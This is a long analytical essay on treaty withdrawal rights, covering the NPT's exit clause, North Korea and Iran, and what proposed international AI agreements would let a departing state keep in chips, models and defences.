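Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits members to exchange equipment, materials and information. Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. The treaty sets no limit on how far they may enrich uranium, provided the use is peaceful and IAEA inspectors can account for the material.

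Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, and state what the events are. The treaty gives nobody the power to reject the state's reasons.

The enrichment plant in the earlier worked example needed a little over three months to turn power-station fuel into material for one bomb, which is about as long as the notice period. A member with such a plant could give notice, start enriching the same day and have the material around the time it left. The inspectors would see this, and other members could object that the work was no longer peaceful, but they would have only those three months to act.

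### Why states want a way out

During the treaty's negotiation, several governments, including Italy's and West Germany's, did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons forever. The drafters therefore included the withdrawal clause and limited the treaty's first term to 25 years. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

Without Article X, a member might have had no lawful way to leave. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies it, or all the parties agree. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed, and North Korea is still a member.

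An exit right can persuade a cautious government to join a treaty. Suppose a government thinks it has a 90% chance of gaining 10 from membership and a 10% chance of losing 120 because circumstances change. It would lose 3 on average by joining, so it stays out. If it could withdraw early enough to limit the loss to 20, it would gain 7 on average and would join. But the exit right also makes the treaty less valuable to the other members, because they cannot be sure that the government will stay.

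Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies treaty design, argues in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016) that details such as notice periods help prevent opportunistic exit. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock 2020) cites her work with Allison Nau for the idea that long notice periods reduce free-riding. For example, a state that wants to stop cutting pollution while its neighbours continue gains less if it must keep cutting for another year.

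Exit clauses are common, and governments use them. Between 1995 and 2021, governments unilaterally ended 176 investment treaties, and India alone ended 75. The NPT's three-month notice period is relatively short. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) covers 86 agreements, and Finke calculates that a four-month notice period would be at the 28th percentile of that sample. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required six months' notice, which the United States gave before leaving in 2002. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve.

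A short notice period reduces the time a departing state is exposed to attack after announcing its plans, but it also gives the other members less time to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare their own defences. The treaty's three months may be enough time to respond to a state that has only a research reactor, but it is very little if the state already has a large stock of enriched uranium.

### The day of exit

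The NPT does not require a departing state to return or destroy anything. The state keeps its reactors, enrichment plants, uranium and trained staff. Most inspections end, because the IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members lasts only while the state belongs to the treaty. Some states also have older agreements for particular imported plants, which they and the IAEA suspended when the broader agreement took effect. Those can come back into force, but they do not cover plants that the state built itself.

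Suppliers may have a right under their own contracts to take back what they supplied. Since 1978, American law has required new nuclear cooperation agreements to include this right when the buyer is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state. The United States can demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied, and any plutonium made with them, if the buyer tests a bomb or ends its inspection agreement with the IAEA.

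The departing state would also find it harder to import nuclear fuel and equipment. Article III forbids the remaining members to supply nuclear fuel or specialised equipment to a state without recognised nuclear status unless the material is under inspection. The treaty recognises only states that tested a bomb before 1967, so building one after leaving would not lift this ban. A country with its own uranium mines and enrichment plant could make its own fuel, but one that bought fuel abroad might have to choose between readmitting inspectors and shutting down its nuclear power stations.

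### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors. The treaty gave North Korea eighteen months to bring an inspection agreement into force, but it took more than six years. Inspectors arrived in 1992, and their samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

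On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw. It cited American military exercises with South Korea and accused the IAEA of bias. The Security Council called on it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. About 8,000 used fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, stayed in North Korea under inspection.

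That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. It then separated the plutonium in the stored rods.

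Many governments denied that North Korea could resume a notice it had suspended almost ten years earlier. They held that it had to give a new one, with a new statement of reasons. If that were the only objection, the dispute would concern just three months, because a new notice in January would have taken effect in April. A broader objection is that a state already violating a treaty should not be able to escape the consequences by leaving. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that other members still do not recognise the withdrawal as legally valid. The UN's usual count of 191 treaty members includes North Korea.

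The treaty's members have never collectively decided what a withdrawing state may keep. At a meeting in 2003, the chair held on to North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to settle whether it was still a member. The IAEA had reported North Korea to the Security Council that February. The Council discussed the case in April but took no action, partly because China was opposed to doing so.

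North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, return to the treaty and abandon its nuclear weapons. The resolution also banned selling it heavy weapons, luxury goods and equipment for its nuclear and missile programmes. The wording leaves unclear whether the withdrawal had legal effect, because "retract" suggests that it did not and "return" suggests that it did. North Korea refused to do either and has tested five more bombs.

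North Korea's conventional forces and its alliance with China were its main protection during the three years and nine months between its withdrawal and its first test. American officials had considered bombing its reactor in 1994, but feared a war in which its artillery would devastate Seoul. In the model's terms, the artillery kept *C*, the cost of coercion, high until the bomb was ready. This is some of the best evidence that retained capability makes exit possible. It also supports the case for a monopoly, because North Korea used its exit to build the weapon the treaty exists to prevent.

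### Attempts to limit what a leaver keeps

After 2003, several governments proposed new rules to stop other states from following North Korea's example. France suggested that a departing state should lose the use of nuclear plants and materials it had obtained from abroad. The European Union proposed that everything a state had acquired for peaceful purposes should stay under inspection after it left. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, wanted the Security Council to require in advance that inspections continue in any state that broke the rules and then left.

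The Council adopted part of this programme in Resolution 1887, passed unanimously in September 2009. The Council promised to consider any notice of withdrawal without delay. It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, a principle that general treaty law already supported. The resolution urged exporters to write into their contracts that, if the buyer ended its inspection agreement, inspections of the supplied items would continue and the supplier could demand the items back.

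These conditions are voluntary for exporters, and a right to demand a reactor back is hard to enforce. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India, which never joined the NPT, with a research reactor for peaceful use. India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept running the reactor until 2010. A supplier can take back unused fuel fairly easily if the other government cooperates, but a large reactor is hard to remove because it is radioactive and fixed in concrete.

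A take-back rule would also not have covered North Korea's most dangerous equipment, its plutonium-producing reactor, which it had built itself from published British designs. The Soviet Union could have asked for the return of a small research reactor it had supplied in the 1960s, but that would not have stopped the bomb programme.

Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, have opposed new conditions on withdrawal. They argue that Article X gives every member a sovereign right to withdraw, and that a review conference cannot change that right by reinterpreting the text. Amending the treaty would require approval from a majority of its members, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every member on the IAEA's board, and the amendment would bind only the states that ratified it.

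Members without nuclear weapons also have a complaint about fairness. They accept inspections that the treaty does not impose on the five nuclear powers, which have not fulfilled their own promise to disarm. The threat to leave is one of their few means of pressure. A strict take-back rule would weaken that threat, and could cut the electricity supply of a state that was leaving for a good reason and did not want a bomb.

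### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's members normally meet every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The action plan they agreed in 2010 contained nothing on withdrawal, and the conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement.

Before the 2026 conference, the United Nations said it expected delegates to consider measures to address withdrawal, among other subjects. The Vienna Group of Ten, which consists of eleven countries including Australia, Canada and Sweden, submitted a paper, *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2026), that covered ways to discourage withdrawal. In an earlier version, the group had called compliance with the treaty a precondition for nuclear cooperation. Separately, 86 members and the European Union endorsed a joint statement on North Korea's weapons, according to a document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

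The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, so it adopted no new measures on withdrawal. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the fourth and last draft no longer mentioned North Korea. South Korea's delegate regretted that members could not send "even a simple message" about North Korea. The next conference is due in 2031.

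Delegates also disagreed over a line in the last draft stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Read literally, "never" would bind Iran even after it left the NPT, whereas the treaty's own ban on nuclear weapons applies only to members. Iran had accepted very similar words in the 2015 nuclear agreement. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage, but the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* puts much of the blame on the United States, which insisted on the line and opposed any condemnation of the attacks on Iran's inspected nuclear plants.

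### Iran's threats to leave

Iran has for years threatened to withdraw. In January 2020 its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said it would consider leaving if European governments took its nuclear programme to the Security Council. The threats became more frequent after the attacks of 2025 and 2026. On 19 September 2026 the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said Iran had not decided whether to leave and that its decision would depend on American behaviour. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that he also set out conditions for ending the war, including the release of frozen Iranian assets and an end to the naval blockade. Rezaei was using the possibility of exit to bargain, as North Korea had in 1993.

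The next day a member of parliament, Hosseinali Haji Deligani, proposed an urgent bill to withdraw, arguing that membership now only harmed Iran. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that senior officials had ruled this out. According to Veto's *Iranian parliamentary proposal to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), he thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating withdrawal could be damaging.

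Pressure in parliament continued through the autumn. In mid-November another member called withdrawal a "serious national demand", Iran's state broadcaster reported in *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (Press TV, 2026). By 23 November withdrawal bills were registered in parliament, and Ebrahim Azizi, a senior member, said deputies were willing to pass them, according to *Iran's parliament is ready to formalise withdrawal urgently* (Tserkovny, 2026). Russia and China do not support withdrawal, according to *Don't expect Iran to leave the NPT soon* (Melnikova, 2026). Iran would need at least one of them to veto new measures against it in the Security Council.

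Iran would have a strong case under the wording of Article X. Two nuclear-armed states have bombed plants that the IAEA was inspecting, and few events could be more closely related to the treaty's subject. But that case would not protect Iran during the notice period. Its enemies have already attacked it twice and could treat the notice as evidence that it had decided to build a bomb.

A state that followed Ardestani's advice would avoid that danger, but only by breaking the treaty first. A state that obeys the treaty announces its withdrawal before it starts building a weapon and is exposed to attack while it builds one, whereas a state that cheats can build the weapon first and then announce its withdrawal. Article X therefore works best for a member that either does not want a bomb or already has some other defence, as North Korea did.

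If Iran left the treaty, take-back rules would affect its power supply more than its ability to make a bomb. Russia built Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr and supplied its fuel, under a contract that requires Iran to send the used fuel back. But Iran made its own centrifuges and used them to enrich its own uranium. No foreign supplier has a contractual right to demand the return of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, the part of the programme that most worries other governments.

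## What would proposed AI agreements let a departing member keep?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a departing state keep its enrichment plants. No treaty yet limits how powerful AI may become, but researchers have drafted several. The drafts differ on whether a departing state could keep its AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large models. One would make the state give up nearly all of them before it left, while two other proposals would let it keep them. Two plans for joint AI projects have no terms for leaving.

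### Why the drafts control chips

A developer makes a large AI model by running a training program on thousands of chips. The program adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training also takes skilled researchers, good algorithms and a lot of data. But a government can't confiscate what researchers know, and anyone can copy an algorithm in minutes. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that few companies can make. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, describes the supply chain in an essay on countries outside an agreement. According to MIRI, American companies, mainly NVIDIA, design most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

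Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chips usually used as the unit of computing power. They are less sure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The MIRI draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, because inspectors can count them but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors.

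Unlike plutonium, chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. A state that left with its chips but could not make or buy more would gradually lose computing power. Chipmaking equipment is therefore worth more to a departing state than chips, and the MIRI draft controls it more strictly. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, which would consider how likely the buyer was to withdraw. They could also cap the world's yearly chip production so that no member could stockpile enough to build superintelligence soon after leaving. These rules would apply years before a member gave notice and would limit what it could take when it left.

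### Leaving under the MIRI draft

A member could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, help the other members certify that it would be unable to build dangerous AI after leaving. It would either permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them abroad to recipients approved by the agreement's Executive Council. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China.

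After leaving, the state would still be subject to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Any member could take them if it had credible evidence that a state was building superintelligence or was about to. Except in emergencies, a member would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, and it could not use the threat of AI as a pretext for annexing territory or changing a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

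A former member could find it hard to prove its innocence. Under the draft's definitions, unapproved training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. The state that used force would also judge the evidence first, because the Council would review the action only afterwards. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

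Scher and colleagues defend these terms by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a right to leave cannot include a right to build it. They expect that if a departing state surrenders its chips under supervision, force against it will be less likely. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement lists orderly withdrawal as one way to avoid military conflict.

In the simple model of coercion, a state that gives up its chips lowers *V*, the value to the others of stopping it, because they have less to fear from it. A state leaving over a trade dispute might therefore be safer without its chips, which reverses the usual argument for keeping capability. But it would have to give them up first and then trust the others to keep their promise about when they would use force. It would also lose the chips that ran ordinary services, such as translation or medical software. The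 draft would let outsiders rent monitored chips over the internet, so a state that left could still depend on members for computing, and Scher and colleagues note that members could forbid these rentals too.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit terms "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record". They also concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and give North Korea as an example.

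The terms would be hardest to enforce against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. If the United States gave notice, it would have to remove or disable most of the world's AI chips, supervised by a Council on which it would presumably keep its veto until it left. The draft also lets members keep their ordinary weapons. It would be very dangerous to coerce a nuclear-armed member that refused to hand over its chips, while a small country would probably have to comply.

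### Switches and licences

Scher and colleagues suggest three further ways to make withdrawal difficult, all of them optional. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Members could make chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew a licence. Or they could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

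Chips with an off switch keep working until somebody uses it, while chips with a licence stop when it runs out unless it is renewed. Suppose each licence lasts thirty days and a member gives its twelve months' notice. If the other members refuse to renew, its chips stop eleven months before it has lawfully left, without anyone ordering an attack. The members could prevent this by issuing licences that last through the notice period, but they would then have less control over a state that used the time to cheat.

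The main text of the draft also allows for something like a switch. Its article on inspections lets the agreement's technical body require chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely if it cannot verify what the chips are doing. The Council could therefore gain the power to shut off a member's computing without an amendment to the agreement.

In the model, a reliable switch raises *p*, the chance that coercion works, almost to 1. It also lowers *C*, what the centre loses by using coercion. If the United States and China each had a switch, either could answer a shutdown with one of its own. A smaller member that controlled no switch, but whose chips had them, would lack this protection. The Council could threaten to turn off that member's computing over a matter unrelated to AI.

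Nobody has yet built chip locks that a determined government could not break. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop locks that would hold against a state trying to break them in secret and facing serious consequences if caught. A state that had openly announced its departure would have less to lose, and could assign hundreds of engineers to work on the chips in its own laboratories. Until such locks exist, the draft relies on inspectors and on gathering the chips in a few places, where other members can watch them and, if necessary, disable them. The planners of 1946, by contrast, wanted to spread atomic plants among nations partly so that several countries could rearm if the agreement failed.

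### Shorter notice and no surrender

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an earlier draft that also sets the ban at 10²⁴ operations, would let a departing state keep its chips. A member could withdraw six months after notifying the UN Secretary-General and stating the extraordinary events behind its decision. It would have no duty to surrender or disable anything. The treaty would also start without an agency that could take the chips, because members would promise only to negotiate one.

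A departing state would keep its chips, but rivals among the remaining members would know where to attack them, because all members would have reported the size and location of their large stocks. The state could move the chips, but a large data centre also needs a power supply and cooling equipment, which are much harder to move.

Finke would shorten the notice period to four months. He considers four qualities that governments might want in the rules for relaxing or ending an AI agreement. He puts accuracy first, which means the rule should track whether the danger has fallen, followed by national sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He thinks a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances is good for sovereignty but does badly on accuracy, because a government can leave while AI is still dangerous, and on verifiability, because others may dispute its reasons.

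Finke recommends a four-month notice period based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and begins building a data centre for them. Members may lose their lead if they are still bound by the limit when the data centre is finished, and construction has taken as little as four months. If members could reliably detect such a project in advance, they could accept a longer notice period.

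Scher and colleagues want the notice period to allow time to disarm the departing state, while Finke wants it to let that state resume AI development before an outsider overtakes it. His proposal does not require the state to surrender its chips, because that would defeat this purpose.

Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI. He therefore defends exit only as a response to an outside rival, which leaves a member that fears the authority itself without protection. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. That treaty is a poor argument for having no exit, because any party could end it on two years' notice, as Japan did in 1934. Finke's agreement would at least expire after five years unless its members agreed to extend it for another two, so a dissatisfied member could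 wait and refuse the extension.

### Joint projects

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. His plan appears in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought published as unfinished work. The project would aim for a monopoly, at least for a time, because MacAskill wants its leaders to be able to slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking them. Members would need the project's approval to train models elsewhere using more than 10²⁷ operations.

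The project would have nine founders, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have important parts of the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

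Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, so the United States might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI. To guard against this, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that unlocking them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

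Cryptographers can already divide a key so that any six of nine parts will rebuild it and any five reveal nothing. Protecting a model while it is in use is harder, because the chips normally have to work with the decrypted weights, and a government that controlled the building might be able to copy them. The switches would then be the main protection, and they would have to work before the copying was finished.

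The draft treaty in MacAskill's plan has no withdrawal clause. Under its terms, it is an interim arrangement that a permanent one would replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Under the general law of treaties, a member might therefore have no right to leave before then unless the others agreed. MacAskill based the plan on Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, and Intelsat's 1971 treaty did let members withdraw. He may not have considered withdrawal yet.

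If a founder left, it could take its part of the key but could not open a model with it. If four founders left together, the remaining five could not unlock any model that needed six parts. A founder could also use its switch before it left. These powers would let a member harm the project or bargain with it, but they would not give the member AI after it left. They also put everyone else at risk. If each of the nine founders could use the switch alone, and each had a 2 percent chance of doing so wrongly in any year, the project would have about a 17 percent chance of a wrongful shutdown every year.

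A former member would have some reason to stay below the training limit and attack nobody. Countries outside the project that met both conditions would be "in good standing". They could buy access to the project's models, and they would receive a small share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The plan relies on cutting off this trade instead of listing military actions, although a project with superintelligence might not need a treaty's permission to use force.

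Abecassis and colleagues, in a proposal published at Oxford, want middle-sized powers to build frontier AI together to depend less on the United States and China, without seeking a monopoly. A joint project would give countries such as France, Canada or South Korea a share in a capability none of them could easily afford alone.

This proposal has no exit terms either, and what a departing member kept would depend on how the founders decided to share the models. If members received licensed copies, a departing state could physically keep its copy even if its licence ended. If a central body ran the models for everyone, the state would lose access when it left. Abecassis and colleagues also propose a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, with other computing spread among the members. They point to French and British work on training a model across separate national centres, each of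 which keeps control of its own machines and data. A member that contributed in this way could keep its computers when it left, but it might have trouble replacing the chips, which would have come from American companies.

### How fast could a leaver train a forbidden model?

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run training program gets about half of that, or 5×10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore take one chip two billion seconds, or about 23,000 days. Dividing that by the number of chips gives the length of the run.

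| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 230 days |

Scher and colleagues give two years for 16 chips because they assume less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed.

Suppose a member has 10,000 chips running permitted office software and medical services. If it left under Miotti's draft, it could lawfully keep those chips and finish a run of 10²⁴ operations two or three days later. The chips are latent capability, like an enrichment plant that makes fuel for power stations. Other governments would have almost no time to respond unless they acted before the member left or were ready to sabotage the run.

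The MIRI draft would let the technical body lengthen that time by requiring slow connections between AI chips. Chips must exchange much more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so a departing state would have to rewire its data centres before it could train anything large. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to start again. They decided that the longer breakout time was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI.

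The exit terms in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would leave a departing state with chips only in groups of 16 or fewer. One group would need years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but 63 groups of 16, or 1,008 chips, could together finish it in 23 days. The draft forbids members from combining small groups, and Scher and colleagues don't expect many chips to be in them. Inspectors would still have to search for these chips during the one-year notice period, because they would have no right to enter the country afterward.

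For the larger run, national totals are more informative. Abecassis and colleagues used a database of known clusters to count computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100s in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. If all of that computing power could be used for one run of 10²⁷ operations, the United States would need about three weeks, China a little over three months and the other G7 countries together nearly ten months. No government could gather every chip for a single run, but the database also misses some chips, and companies have installed many more since then.

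These calculations cover only the time on the chips. A developer also needs time for experiments, failed runs and further training after the main run. It needs experienced staff, who are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and quote the head of an Amazon laboratory who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Some of the most useful training data, such as answers written and checked by experts, is private and expensive. A departing state without these people and data could take far longer than the times in the table.

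Better algorithms would shorten the time. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 100,000 chips 230 days to train would take the same chips less than nine days. Their draft would ban the research behind such improvements, but a state that left would be free of the ban, and its researchers would still know what they had already learned.

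The comparison with a bomb is also limited because physicists can estimate how much enriched uranium a weapon needs, but nobody knows how many operations it would take to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3×10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit in the MIRI draft, and was not superintelligent. A state could therefore cross the limit within days of leaving and still be years from superintelligence. It could also be much closer than anyone realised, which is why Scher and colleagues set the limit so low.

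### Models that anyone can download

A departing state would also keep any AI models it had already downloaded. Several companies publish the weights of their models, and no government can recall every copy. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could not stop people from using these *open-weight* models. Their draft instead limits further training of such models to 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for training a new model.

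The best open-weight models are only months behind the best models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found on its own index that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

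*How far behind are open models?* compares results on seventeen benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how it would do on unfamiliar work.

A downloaded model's value to a departing state would depend on the agreement the state had left. Under a halt like the one in the MIRI draft, members could not lawfully train anything much better, so the model would stay close to the best available for as long as the halt held. Under MacAskill's plan, the joint project would keep improving its models, so a former member with an old download would fall further behind each month.

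A downloaded model also needs chips to run on. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers within three days. The model has about 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, while the largest group of chips a state could keep under the MIRI exit terms has 1,280 gigabytes. The state could run smaller models, or run the large one slowly with part of it in ordinary computer memory, but it could not easily serve a whole country that way.

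A departing member that kept its large clusters, as Miotti's draft and Finke's proposal would allow, could use downloaded models to become much more self-sufficient. Its hospitals, offices and software companies could go on working if the other members cut off access to their AI services. The models might also help its researchers build better ones. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing AI could speed up work on superintelligence very much. If that changed, they warned, an agreement would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Models have improved a great deal since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, and that open-weight models reach the same level about four months later.

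Governments could still stop new releases of open-weight models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for this as the models become more dangerous, and they warn middle powers not to rely on getting the next model. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Each release before any ban adds to what a state could keep after leaving, and a later agreement would have to account for the models people had already downloaded.

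## Can the means to defend an exit be separated from the means of catastrophe?

A departing member could use chips and downloaded models to support itself or to build something dangerous. Other capabilities, such as a store of grain, help a state survive a blockade without threatening anyone. One proposal is therefore to let members keep what makes them hard to coerce and have them give up only what could kill millions of people or endanger everyone. For instance, the authority might hold the only nuclear weapons while its members kept infantry, air defences, power stations and food.

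This works only if the capabilities members keep are strong enough to protect an exit, and if inspectors can tell them apart from the forbidden ones.

### Jervis's four cases

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis studied how states that arm only for protection can frighten one another into arming further. He argued that the danger depends on whether territory is easier to hold than to take, and on whether the weapons that protect a state differ from those it would need to attack. These two conditions give four cases.

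If attacking is easier than defending, and offensive and defensive weapons look the same, even a state that wants only to be left alone has to prepare to attack, and does best by striking first. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 resembled this case, because its leaders believed attackers would win quickly.

If defending is easier than attacking but defensive and offensive weapons look the same, states still worry about one another, though each new weapon protects its owner more than it threatens anyone else. Jervis thought most of history was like this.

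If attacking is easier than defending but offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, a peaceful state can show its intentions by not buying offensive weapons. When a state does buy them, its neighbours get a warning, though an attack may still succeed.

The safest case is when defending is easier than attacking and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Jervis argued that Europe could have been in this position before 1914 if its leaders had understood their weapons. Their mistaken belief that attacking was easier made the situation far more dangerous than the technology alone would have.

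A global authority would want its members in this safest position, with forces that could protect a country but not conquer one. But Jervis's distinction between defence and attack doesn't separate safe weapons from catastrophic ones. He counted nuclear missiles on submarines as defensive because they could retaliate against cities but were probably too inaccurate to destroy the other side's missiles. Tanks are much more useful for conquest, but a tank can't kill a million people. The weapons that members kept would have to be both defensive and limited in the harm they could do.

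### Armies that can only defend

In the 1970s and 1980s, West European researchers tried to design such armies, mainly for West Germany, under the name *non-offensive defence*. Horst Afheldt, a German researcher, proposed spreading small infantry units with anti-tank missiles across the whole country, so that an invader would meet resistance everywhere but find no large target to bomb. Another design added a few tank units that relied on a fixed network of depots, so they could move quickly at home but not far beyond the border. Territorial defence, the system that gave Slovenia its local forces, rests on similar principles.

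These researchers did not think equal forces would make two sides safe. Science for Peace credits the Danish researcher Anders Boserup with the point that stability depends on both sides being stronger in defence than in attack. In an invented example, an authority can attack with a strength of 100 and defend with 150, while a member can attack with 30 and defend with 120. Neither can conquer the other, though the authority is much stronger overall. The member's advantage at home is plausible because defenders can prepare their positions and have shorter supply lines.

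The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev adopted some of these ideas, and in December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Soviet bloc then collapsed, so nobody found out how well a purely defensive army would have fought there.

Critics doubted that such an army could stay purely defensive. In 1973 Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive, to cover its attack across the Suez Canal. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones, smuggled into Russia in lorries, to attack bombers at air bases, including one in Siberia. An army that can move quickly across a very large country can usually invade a small neighbour too.

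An army that cannot advance has trouble retaking lost territory, and its attacker can regroup safely across the border. Such an army can also do little to protect other countries. If several members wanted to defend one that was leaving, their forces would have to be able to reach it.

An authority might not need to invade. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, for 78 days. The Yugoslav army hid its forces in Kosovo and lost few tanks, but the government still gave up control of the province. A blockade could have a similar effect on a member that imported its food or fuel.

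In *Self-Reliant Defense Without Bankruptcy or War*, Sharp (1992) objected that non-offensive defence was essentially guerrilla warfare with advanced weapons. He expected it to cause immense civilian casualties and thought either side could still escalate. To warn of the dangers of guerrilla war, he noted that Yugoslavia lost about 10.6 percent of its population in the Second World War, partly through fighting among its own partisans.

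A defensive army that worked well would create a different problem, because air defences that protected a government leaving lawfully would also protect a secret bomb factory. The authority would have to find such a factory before the member finished building its defences, or limit every member's defences.

### Defence without weapons

Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, proposed *civilian-based defence* as an alternative to military defence. A government would train its people to refuse to work for an occupier. Officials would ignore the occupier's orders, and citizens would try to win over the occupier's soldiers and turn foreign opinion against it. Sharp thought this would cost little and would leave no army that could seize power at home.

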